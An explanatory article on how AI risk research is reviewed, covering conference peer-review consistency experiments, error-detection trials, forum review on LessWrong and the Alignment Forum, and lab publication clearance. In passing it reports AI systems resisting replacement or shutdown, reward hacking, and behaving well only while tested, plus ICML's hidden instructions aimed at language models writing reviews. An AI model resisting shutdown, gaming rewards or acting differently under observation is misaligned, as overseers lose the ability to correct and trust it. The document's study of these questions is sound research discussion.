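# Peer review, outsiders and expert disagreement in AI risk research

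## What counts as peer review, an outsider and an expert on AI risk?

AI risk research studies how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how people might prevent it. The gravest outcome it considers is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Much of the case for taking that outcome seriously first appeared in books, institute reports and web forums rather than the usual scientific journals and conferences, and some of the people who made it were self-taught. Informed people still disagree enormously about the risk. Many of them state a probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe, known as p(doom). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who shared a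 Turing Award for work on neural networks and thinks it is effectively zero. Field gives no time limit for either figure.

Few readers can fully check the arguments about AI risk themselves. Most rely on indirect signs, such as whether specialists have reviewed a claim and whether the person making it knows the subject. Both signs are harder to interpret in this field than in most.

### How peer review works

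Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by other specialists, usually anonymous, before a journal or conference accepts it. At a journal, the author sends the manuscript to an editor, normally a researcher in the same field, who rejects unsuitable work immediately and looks for two or three reviewers for the rest. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that the editor of one medical journal has to contact up to 45 people to get the reviews a paper needs. Each reviewer writes a report on the paper's faults and recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. The author then revises the paper, sometimes after running new experiments, and answers the criticisms point by point. The editor may send the new version back to the same reviewers, sometimes more than once, before deciding. Scientific American reports that authors often wait six months or more for publication.

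Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, publishes mainly through conferences, which follow a fixed calendar. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, authors submit a paper of at most nine pages plus appendices, with their names removed. Reviewers indicate which papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign them. The NeurIPS (2026) timetable gave reviewers from 29 May to 25 June to write their reports. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot scheme in which the chair also tells authors early which criticisms they must answer to have a chance of acceptance. Authors saw their reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to reply. Discussion ran to 10 August, and the area chairs then wrote their recommendations.

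Conference review differs from journal review most in how it handles revision. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook lets authors answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and report new results, but not submit a changed paper. A journal reviewer can insist on another experiment and inspect it months later, while a conference reviewer mostly has to accept or reject the paper as it stands. Conferences also differ in scale. NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,575 submissions, 5,290 acceptances and 21,921 technical reviewers for its 2025 meeting, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives 30,709 submissions for 2026. Many reviewers are also authors at the same meeting, and NeurIPS hides the reviews of their papers from them while the reviews they owe are late.

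A preprint is a paper that its author makes public before peer review, or without it, usually on the online archive arXiv, where it typically appears within a day of submission. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and has the form of scholarly work, but they do not review it, so a paper's presence on arXiv does not show that a specialist has checked the argument. NeurIPS accepts papers that are already public as preprints, so a reviewer sometimes knows who wrote an anonymized submission.

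Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the figure of two years earlier, and announces a tighter limit on submissions as a stopgap. An older restriction may matter more for AI risk research. The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles and position papers to pass peer review first, after a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. A position paper argues for a view instead of presenting new results, so an essay on why advanced AI might escape human control would often count as one, while an experiment on an existing chatbot would not.

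### Proofs, experiments and forecasts

How much a reviewer can do depends on what the paper claims. Some AI risk papers prove theorems. A theorem might show that, under stated assumptions, an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. A single wrong step invalidates the proof, and a competent reader can find that step in hours or weeks without waiting for real-world events. But the proof does not establish whether its assumptions fit the systems that companies build, so applying a theorem about idealised agents to a commercial chatbot requires separate evidence.

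Other claims come from experiments. A researcher might tell a model in a simulated office that it will be replaced, then count how often it tries to prevent this. If the company that owns the model still offers it, a second team can repeat the test within weeks or months, and might get a very different count by changing the wording of the instructions. It is less clear whether second teams do this. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, and by Navaie's own interval, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Reassuring results also raise a logical difficulty, because safety researchers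 want to show that a system will not do something under any conditions, including ones nobody tried, and a system might behave well only because it is being tested.

The central claims in the debate are of a third kind, arguments or forecasts about systems that nobody has built. Examples are "An AI far more capable than people would resist being switched off" and "There is a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100." Critics can attack the reasoning today. They can sometimes test a premise on present systems, though they then have to argue that future systems will be similar. The forecast itself can't be checked until its date, which may be decades away. Researchers can't settle it sooner by experiment because, as Navaie puts it, they cannot ethically "test to failure" when the failure could be civilisation-scale. They also lack the record of crashes, near misses and accident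 rates that aircraft engineers learn from. Even the eventual outcome would teach little. After an extinction nobody would be left to check the forecast, and if 2100 passes without a catastrophe, that is also the likely result if the chance really was 10%.

A reviewer can therefore catch a contradiction or a missed objection in a paper of this kind, but has no result to check the conclusion against. If the conclusion depends on how plausible a premise seems, the reviewer's verdict is another opinion in the dispute.

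### Where the work was done

The field's early work was almost all argument and forecast, since there were no capable systems to test. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many of today's prominent researchers credit his essays and his long Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them in, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. A 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the thought experiment of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which sacrifices everything else to it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute studied such questions at the University of Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

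Machine-learning researchers joined in large numbers later. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark. According to the same paper, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also appeared that year. It turned the philosophers' worries into five technical problems, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward through a shortcut its designers did not intend. Researchers could study reward hacking on systems they already had, so part of the field moved from argument to experiment.

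Research on AI risk was slow to reach formal publication. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) still described much of the thinking on existential risk from AI as "informally written", and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that AI safety had workshops at the big conferences but no conference of its own.

By then much of the work had moved to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They had the computers and the models, but they also had commercial secrets. From about 2022, according to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over what staff could publish. Checks by a company's policy, communications and legal staff are not peer review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that such staff combed through drafts there, and that most comments from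 outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour.

AI risk research is also done at non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models. Many depend on donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. The best-known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article is nonetheless critical of the arrangement. These groups often bypass conferences, partly because conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Much of the work appears as preprints or on LessWrong, an open web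 forum where readers' comments partly serve as reviews.

### Several ways to be an outsider

Given this history, "outsider" needs a qualifier because it can mean several things. An outsider may lack the usual degree, a post at a university, company or institute, or a publication record. They may have all of these, but in another discipline. Or they may be outside the AI safety community, the network of researchers, non-profits, funders and forums that formed around reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

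Yudkowsky has no university degree, yet few people are more central to the AI alignment community. Bostrom had a doctorate and an Oxford post, but in philosophy, which made him an outsider to machine learning. Russell was clearly an insider in that field. But even a machine-learning professor with a hundred papers can be an outsider on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's members-only offshoot. Transformer reports that members have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that the moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the community as "very fringe". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises criticisms from other scholars, who accuse the community of excluding voices from outside its own group.

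The rules for the 2027 ICLR conference define a "new author" as anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a neighbouring field. If nobody on the author list has a paper at a recognised conference or journal, ICLR allows each of them only one such submission. Degrees and posts don't count, so a philosophy professor who has published only in philosophy journals is new, while an independent researcher, someone without any institutional post, is no longer new after one accepted paper. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule and found that the most recent newcomers, 29% of the authors in their model, led 76% of the papers it blocked. They assumed that newcomers were as able as everyone else. All three describe themselves as independent researchers, so they have some stake in the issue.

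How much peer review, outsider status or expertise should count depends on the claim. A missing degree is no reason to doubt a proof that others can check line by line. In AI risk research, readers are most tempted to rely on credentials for long-range forecasts, because they can check nothing else, but no degree certifies that someone can make such forecasts accurately.

### Expert in what?

People who build AI systems know how training works and where it goes wrong, and they can spot an argument about an AI's "goals" that rests on a mistaken picture of the machinery. A forecast that ignores this expertise is likely to be poor. But the long-run effects of AI also depend on what companies, armies and governments do with it, and engineers have no special training in how those institutions behave. Engineers also see the result of altering a training run in hours or weeks, whereas nobody has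 yet seen how a forecast about the effects of superhuman AI turned out. Full-time safety researchers lack this feedback too, so ten years of work makes them familiar with the arguments without giving them a record of correct predictions.

Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience or publications to measure their familiarity with concepts from AI safety and machine learning, and 111 answered. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Many arguments about AI risk rest on this idea, which is that systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation. A third knew equally little about the alignment problem. The safety researchers knew these ideas but were less familiar with some machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.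 The comparison is shaky, because only about ten respondents were safety researchers and most of those came through a single fellowship. Knowing a term is also a crude test of understanding, since 41% of the whole sample barely knew Markov random fields either. Still, the result is consistent with the view that each group holds part of the relevant knowledge, which is a reason to ask what subject people are experts in when someone cites them as "the experts".

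### Confidence and calibration

Forecasting skill is another separate matter, and it can be measured when outcomes are known. A person's confidence in a claim is the probability they give it. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. Suppose a forecaster makes 50 predictions and gives each an 80% chance. If 40 come true, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, which is 60%, the forecaster is overconfident. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

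A p(doom) is a forecast of a single event, but calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, another gives 20%, and no catastrophe happens by then. The first person gave 99% to what happened and the second gave 80%, so the outcome favours the first by 99 to 80, or about 1.24 to 1, which is very weak evidence after a wait of more than seventy years. Learning anything sooner about either person's calibration requires looking at their forecasts on other questions, preferably about AI and with dates that have already passed, and then judging how far skill on those questions carries over to an event without precedent.

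## What does formal review catch, and does it change authors' minds?

Researchers have tested peer review mainly by giving the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers to see how often they agree, and by planting errors in a paper to see how many the reviewers find. Most of this evidence comes from machine learning and medicine. None of it deals with AI risk papers, so it is unclear how far it applies to them.

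### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS randomly picked about a tenth of the conference's 1,678 submissions and sent each to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Committees that accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but by less than many researchers had expected.

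The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers and did not tell the committees about it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%), compared with the 35% expected from random decisions. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. Rejections look more reliable than acceptances mostly because both committees rejected most papers. Random decisions would have made these rates about 77% and 23%, so review reduced both by about a third.

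The choice of papers for special honours was close to random. One committee chose 29 of the papers for a talk or a "spotlight", the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

After the decisions were out, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior chairs what the other committee had written about the papers on which the two committees disagreed. They received comments on 99 of these 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the chair conceded that the other committee was right. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that they judged fatally flawed, although one committee had accepted them. With a single committee, some or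 all of these would probably have appeared at the conference. The experiment can't show how many papers had flaws that both committees missed.

Discussion barely increased agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 for the first reviews and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to explain the disagreement by splitting each 2014 score into three parts:

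score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal view of this paper

They estimated a variance of 1.28 for the part of a score that reviewers share, 0.24 for reviewers' leniency and 1.27 for opinion peculiar to one reviewer. After correcting for leniency, the shared part made up 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variation. The individual opinions are not necessarily mistakes, since reviewers differ in expertise and in how much they care about novelty.

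Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, but they would still choose badly. They therefore checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, those with better scores tended to attract more citations. They concluded that review in 2014 was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence rather than truth, and a provocative paper on AI risk might get hundreds of them from people who think it is wrong.

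### Planted errors

To test whether reviewers notice mistakes, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Smith (1997) reports in *Peer review*, an editorial in the same journal, that of the 221 people who responded, half found two errors or fewer, 16% found none, and nobody found more than five.

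A later, larger trial at the BMJ tested whether training helped reviewers find errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to a control group. The reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors added. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and they found an average of between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, has since pooled ten studies and found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

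An individual reviewer in these trials found between a quarter and a third of the serious mistakes. Several reviewers together find more. If three reviewers worked independently and each had a one-in-three chance of catching any given error, together they would catch about 70%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous errors and miss the same obscure ones. However, error counts may understate how useful reviewers are to an editor, since a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the rest.

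The trials are a better guide to reviews of AI experiments than to reviews of arguments about future AI. Medical reviewers broadly agree on what counts as an error in a clinical trial, such as a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments. Reviewers of an essay on future AI may disagree about its premises, so anyone planting errors in one would first have to settle part of that dispute.

Smith also complained that nobody had tested peer review against publication without it, for example by letting editors publish what they liked and leaving readers to find the faults. Evidence that reviewers miss most errors doesn't show that unreviewed papers are just as good. They may well be worse, since they still contain the two or three errors a reviewer might have caught.

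### Errors in published proofs

Computers can now check published mathematical proofs line by line, which offers another way to see what review misses. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had rewritten the whole proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

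Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the errors formalization exposed were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables or conditions that an author forgot to state. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more notable, about one for every 15 articles. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result on which the classification depends. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it in a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

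A false step stayed in the published proof of a famous theorem for forty years, and the theorem survived. The Axiom result is evidence against trusting every detail of published arguments, but weak evidence that published conclusions in mathematics are often wrong. It would be risky to assume that conclusions about AI risk are as reliable. Group theorists had used the classification for decades and had many chances to run into a contradiction if it were false. A false step in an argument about superhuman AI might also be harmless, but nobody can test the conclusion on hundreds of known cases.

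Checking by computer also works only where someone can state the claim exactly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released together in October. About 45% came with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake Lean is very good at catching. A theorem about idealised agents could be checked in the same way, but not a forecast that AI will disempower humanity by 2100.

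### Conference review in 2025 and 2026

The consistency experiments were run at conferences much smaller than today's. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions to that year's conference and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the papers before a decision. ICLR gives its acceptance rate as 27.4% of all valid submissions, but it accepted 39% of the papers that remained until the decision.

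NeurIPS submissions rose more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that committees disagreed more in 2021. Submissions have more than doubled since, and the 2025 program chairs think that scale now adds noise. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), they write that they had to recruit many first-time area chairs, and that experienced reviewers may struggle with topics for which a community of experts is still forming. Parts of AI safety fit that description well. The chairs also relied less on reviewers' own choices of what to read, because some people had formed rings to approve each other's papers. The greater use of automatic matching probably introduced noise too.

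The chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores only to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. An author who sees a score rise from 4 to 6 may therefore wrongly think that the reply persuaded the reviewer.

*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates noise in peer review without having papers reviewed twice. It uses ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate how often two committees would disagree. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation for 2021 matches the 23% disagreement rate that NeurIPS observed in its real experiment. This is encouraging, but a match in one year at another conference is a limited test.

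Reviewers also now use AI to write their reports, and conferences have responded differently. NeurIPS banned it for the 2026 datasets and evaluations track. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, let authors choose in 2026 between a strict and a more permissive policy on reviewers' use of language models, and matched them with reviewers who accepted the same policy. According to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a first-hand account, the organisers hid a machine-readable instruction in each paper telling language models to use certain phrases. If those phrases appeared in a review written under the strict policy, the organisers checked it by hand and rejected the offending reviewer's own papers. One of the papers in the area chair's batch was rejected for this reason.

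The choice of LLM policy seems to have made almost no difference to scores. Voss (2026), in the news report *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, describes a preprint that found a gap of 0.002 points across 24,661 submissions. Voss suggests that reviewers either ignored the rules or got help that barely changed their judgement. Neither authors nor reviewers were assigned a policy at random, so other differences between the groups could have hidden an effect. More importantly, equal scores do not show that the reviews caught errors equally well, because a language model could give a typical score and write a fluent report that misses a flaw in a proof.

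For its 2026 main track, NeurIPS designed a randomised experiment that can provide better evidence about cause and effect. For each paper, it assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, with a language model and minimal guidance, or with a language model and more structured guidance.

AI may prove more useful for finding errors than for scoring papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes running a few dozen published mathematics papers through AI. It flagged mistakes in five, including a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, and all five were real. This was one mathematician's informal check, with no count of the errors that the AI missed, but the errors it found had got past the authors and the journals.

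### How far a decision should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks a paper has a 50% chance of being sound, and that reviewers accept 60% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones. Of 200 such papers, 100 would be sound. Reviewers would accept 60 sound papers and 30 unsound ones, so 60 of the 90 accepted papers, or 67%, would be sound. They would reject 40 sound papers and 70 unsound ones, so 40 of the 110 rejected papers, or 36%, would be sound. The decision should noticeably change the reader's estimate, but more than a third of rejected papers would still be sound.

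A reader's confidence in an accepted claim should depend on how likely it seemed beforehand as well as on the reviewers' decision. If the reader first gives a surprising claim a 10% chance, acceptance by the same reviewers raises that to only 18%.

A paper that was never submitted keeps its 50% chance of being sound, unless the choice not to submit is itself informative. Suppose authors hold back 20 of the 100 sound papers and 60 of the 100 unsound ones because they fear criticism. Then only 20 of the 80 unsubmitted papers are sound, and the chance falls to 25%. If authors skip review because it is slow, the reason Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave Transformer, their choice has little to do with soundness and the figure should hardly change. A company might even hold back its best work to protect a commercial secret. It is therefore a mistake to treat every unreviewed AI risk paper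 as if reviewers had rejected it.

The 60% and 30% are illustrative. The NeurIPS experiments can't supply real values, because nobody knows which papers were sound and because committees also reject sound papers they find dull. The planted-error trials come closer, but their headline results are for how many errors reviewers found, not how many papers they rejected. For a long-range forecast about AI, the two acceptance rates are probably close, since reviewers have no outcome to check the forecast against. If they accepted 50% of sound forecasts and 45% of unsound ones, acceptance would raise the chance that a forecast is sound from 50% to only 53%.

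Reading the reviews is often better than relying on the decision. NeurIPS publishes them for accepted papers. If a reviewer points to a specific false step and the reader can confirm it, that should count far more than the committee's verdict.

### What reviews do to authors' confidence

Authors greatly overestimate their chances of acceptance. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked people who had submitted to NeurIPS in 2021 how likely the conference was to accept their papers. The median answer was 70%, even though the survey included the recent acceptance rate of about 21%. The conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

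When authors gave their paper up to a 35% chance of acceptance, their predictions were fairly well calibrated. Above that level, their confidence had no relation to the paper's chances. Rastogi and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a prediction and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Experience helped only a little. Authors senior enough for NeurIPS to invite them as area chairs scored 0.33, while an author who answered 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19. Some authors may have exaggerated their chances in case a reviewer saw their answers, although they were promised that reviewers would not.

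An author who overestimates a paper's chance of acceptance could still be right that the paper is good, and wrong only about how reviewers would receive it. But co-authors also disagreed with each other about quality. When two of them ranked the same pair of their joint papers, their rankings differed 32% of the time, about as often as authors' rankings differed from the conference's decisions.

Rastogi and colleagues then asked authors whether the reviews had changed their view of their paper's scientific contribution. About half of the answers reported a change. Among papers that were later rejected, over 30% of the answers reported a more favourable view, leaving at most about 20% that reported a less favourable one. Authors answered after reading the first reviews but before the final decision, so their answers reflect the reviewers' comments rather than the rejection. The survey received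 only 12.3% of the possible answers. Some authors with bad reviews had already withdrawn their papers, and others may have chosen not to respond, so the true balance was probably less favourable.

None of these studies asked authors how confident they were about AI risk. Judging from the general evidence, people who write about it probably overestimate how well specialists outside their circle would receive their work, as other authors do, and detailed criticism would probably change what many of them think of a particular paper. But a researcher can accept that one paper is weak and keep the same p(doom), because that probability also rests on other arguments and on the views of colleagues. The NeurIPS survey doesn't indicate which way review would move p(doom), since reviews there raised authors' opinions of their work more often than they lowered them. It also can't show whether never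 submitting work makes people more confident, because everyone in the survey had chosen to submit.

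## How is AI risk research checked outside journals?

Researchers who never send their work to a journal or conference can still get criticism from forum readers, colleagues who see a draft, specialists paid by a funder or, if they work at a company, its staff. These checks differ in who can take part and whether anyone has to read the work closely.

### Forum comments and membership

On LessWrong, anyone can comment on a post, and readers vote it up or down. Nobody assigns reviewers, so the scrutiny a post gets depends on who takes an interest. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, adamShimi (2021) asked which posts deserved an in-depth review. Charlie Steiner mentioned having written a post that had never received any feedback, and two other writers offered posts that had drawn little attention or less feedback than they expected. If a post has no critical comments, a reader can't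 tell whether specialists found nothing wrong or never read it.

The Alignment Forum shares its software and database with LessWrong, but only members can publish on the Forum without approval. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* put the membership at 50 to 100 in August 2021, drawn from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind and their collaborators. Members can also promote any LessWrong post or comment to the Forum. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit work directly. It appears on LessWrong immediately, and moderators decide within three days whether to accept it on the Forum, explaining any refusal in at least one sentence. They consider, among other things, whether several members are already discussing it. Acceptance therefore suggests that a post interests established researchers, but not that any of them has checked its argument step by step.

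Before that change, the Forum was harder to join. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student who studied the inner workings of AI models described applying three times without an answer. The student had written a long survey of recent papers with a co-author who was a member, and the co-author had to post it and handle the comments. A moderator apologised and explained that the Forum chose whom to invite and did not normally answer applications. Almost all the researchers the moderators had consulted said they would not take part in an open forum, because most open forums are of such low quality. The student replied that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier.

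In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator said people were usually invited after writing LessWrong comments that members promoted, doing good alignment work under a name the moderator recognised, or attending certain events. A familiar name therefore helped, unlike in conference review, where reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper.

### Later and longer reviews

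LessWrong also holds an annual review of older posts. According to a notice under *Announcing ILIAD theoretical AI alignment conference*, a 2024 post, that post would become eligible at the end of 2025, and the site features the top fifty or so. Users first cast preliminary votes, which help reviewers decide what to read, and then write reviews and vote again. By then, readers know whether an idea was useful to later work. But if a post contains a mistake, others may have built on it for a year or more before anyone reviews the post.

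*Review AI Alignment posts* urged researchers to use the annual review as a trial run for a proper review process for alignment research. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed that much of the field's work was confused or asserted points without arguing for them, but he doubted that reviews would help because reviewers would have to reason better than the authors. Another commenter replied that reviewers only had to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah conceded this but still did not expect reviewers to catch many errors.

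Shah's other reason was that forum reviewers were likely to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work is worth pursuing at all, whereas academic reviewers mostly assume the problem is worth studying and concentrate on the details of the paper. A reader who already knows those disagreements learns little from a review that repeats them, but almost everyone would find it useful to learn that an experiment lacks a control group.

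In 2021, forum members Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret set out to review a range of posts in depth, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and draw up guidelines for an official review process. In the second review, Perret summarised a research agenda by Abram Demski, identified its hypotheses and examined its relevance to the field. The LessWrong team supported the project, but it remained unofficial, and the reviewers could not require revisions.

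Readers who responded to adamShimi also raised the problem of when to review. John Wentworth pointed out that many forum posts explore half-formed ideas, and that demanding rigour from all of them would discourage people from sharing them. He suggested that authors mark the claims they are confident about and invite others to try to refute them. Readers could then distinguish claims that had survived serious criticism from speculation that nobody had tried to refute. But authors would have to volunteer, and those who most need criticism may be the least likely to ask for it.

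### Private drafts and invited reviewers

Much of the most detailed criticism happens in private. Researchers share drafts as online documents, and colleagues comment in the margins. Shah, for example, regularly gave authors feedback on their papers, but estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because it would have to make sense to people with very different backgrounds. Such comments can help an author greatly, but later readers see at most a list of names in the acknowledgements and can't tell what those people objected to or whether the author changed anything. Private review also excludes authors who don't know anyone to ask.

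A funder or author sometimes invites specialists to write formal reviews of a long report. Coefficient Giving has commissioned reviews of some of its own reports. Invited reviewers can come from outside the AI safety community, and their reviews may be public. But whoever commissions the reviews picks the reviewers, often pays them and usually intends to publish the report whatever they say. A reviewer who hopes for more work from the same funder also has a reason to soften criticism.

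The Unjournal offers more independent review. It pays for public evaluations of research outside the journal system, mainly in economics and policy. In April 2026, its team discussed whether to cover more technical AI safety research and whether to evaluate a post by the philosopher Toby Ord about how much further one method of training AI can improve it (*Team Discussion*, 2026). An evaluator could check the numbers Ord inferred from published charts, which casual readers seldom do.

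### Clearance inside companies

Research at a frontier lab usually also needs the company's approval, and nobody outside the company takes part in that decision. The former OpenAI employee who said most outside comments on drafts were about appearances also told Transformer that the process influenced which projects people chose, since few researchers want to spend months on work they may not be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

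If other labs behave similarly, their published papers understate the problems their researchers find. Critics usually accuse the AI safety community of the opposite bias. The evidence is thin, since it comes from former staff of one company, and their experiences varied. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this would be harder now.

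### The case for informal review

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, argued in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* that forums are better than journal review at filtering out bad work and drawing attention to good work. Readers can judge posts in their own specialty and use votes and comments to decide which others deserve their time. A promising paper may fail at a journal because none of its two or three reviewers sees its value, whereas on a forum every specialist can see the paper, and only one needs to recognise its promise and alert the rest. Dai added that commenters have reason to be careful because a foolish objection publicly damages their reputation.

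This argument is more convincing about finding good ideas than about finding errors. One enthusiastic reader can draw attention to a neglected idea, but someone still has to check the proof or the data, and on a forum everyone can leave that to others. One of Dai's critics described an article that two anonymous reviewers had greatly improved by finding important flaws. The journal had required them to write several pages each, and the author thought the same people might have ignored the article if it had just been posted online.

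Academics in the discussion also disputed Dai's claim that cranks are easy to spot. One had given up trying to identify them on the forum because it took too much effort. Dai suggested that a busy academic read only posts with many votes or with praise from someone they trust. This saves time but makes the reader depend on the judgement of people already on the forum.

Dai also accepted that forum discussion probably works as well as it does partly because no money depends on it. Dai expected online debates to become political if funders used them to award grants. A good reputation on the forums can now help someone get a job or a grant in AI safety, so forums may have lost some of the advantage Dai described.

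Speed is a stronger argument for informal review. A forum reader can point out a mistake within hours, while the author is still working on the subject and can correct the post, whereas a conference reviewer may find it months later, after a newer model has replaced the one in the experiment. Informal review also lets authors reach people who know the subject. A conference may have no reviewer who has read the earlier work on, for example, how an AI's goals might change during training.

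### The case against it

Academic critics reply that comments can't do a reviewer's main job because they come after publication, whereas an editor can insist on a correction beforehand. The author can ignore an objection, and a false claim may have spread by the time anyone refutes it. If the author and a commenter argue at length, most readers of the post won't reach the end of the argument.

Commenters are also self-selected, and many have no training in the subject. They usually write under a lasting name, even if it is a pseudonym. Dai saw public reputation as an incentive to be careful, but it can equally make commenters more hesitant than anonymous reviewers to criticize a popular author or a possible employer.

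Some safety researchers also object to how claims gain acceptance. Someone writes a post to show that an idea is plausible, and readers reasonably conclude that it is worth investigating. Others then hear that many people take it seriously and start to treat it as probably true. Soon people do research that assumes it, although nobody has defended it in detail. On this view, funders and officials should give most weight to claims that have passed peer review, while researchers remain free to explore the others.

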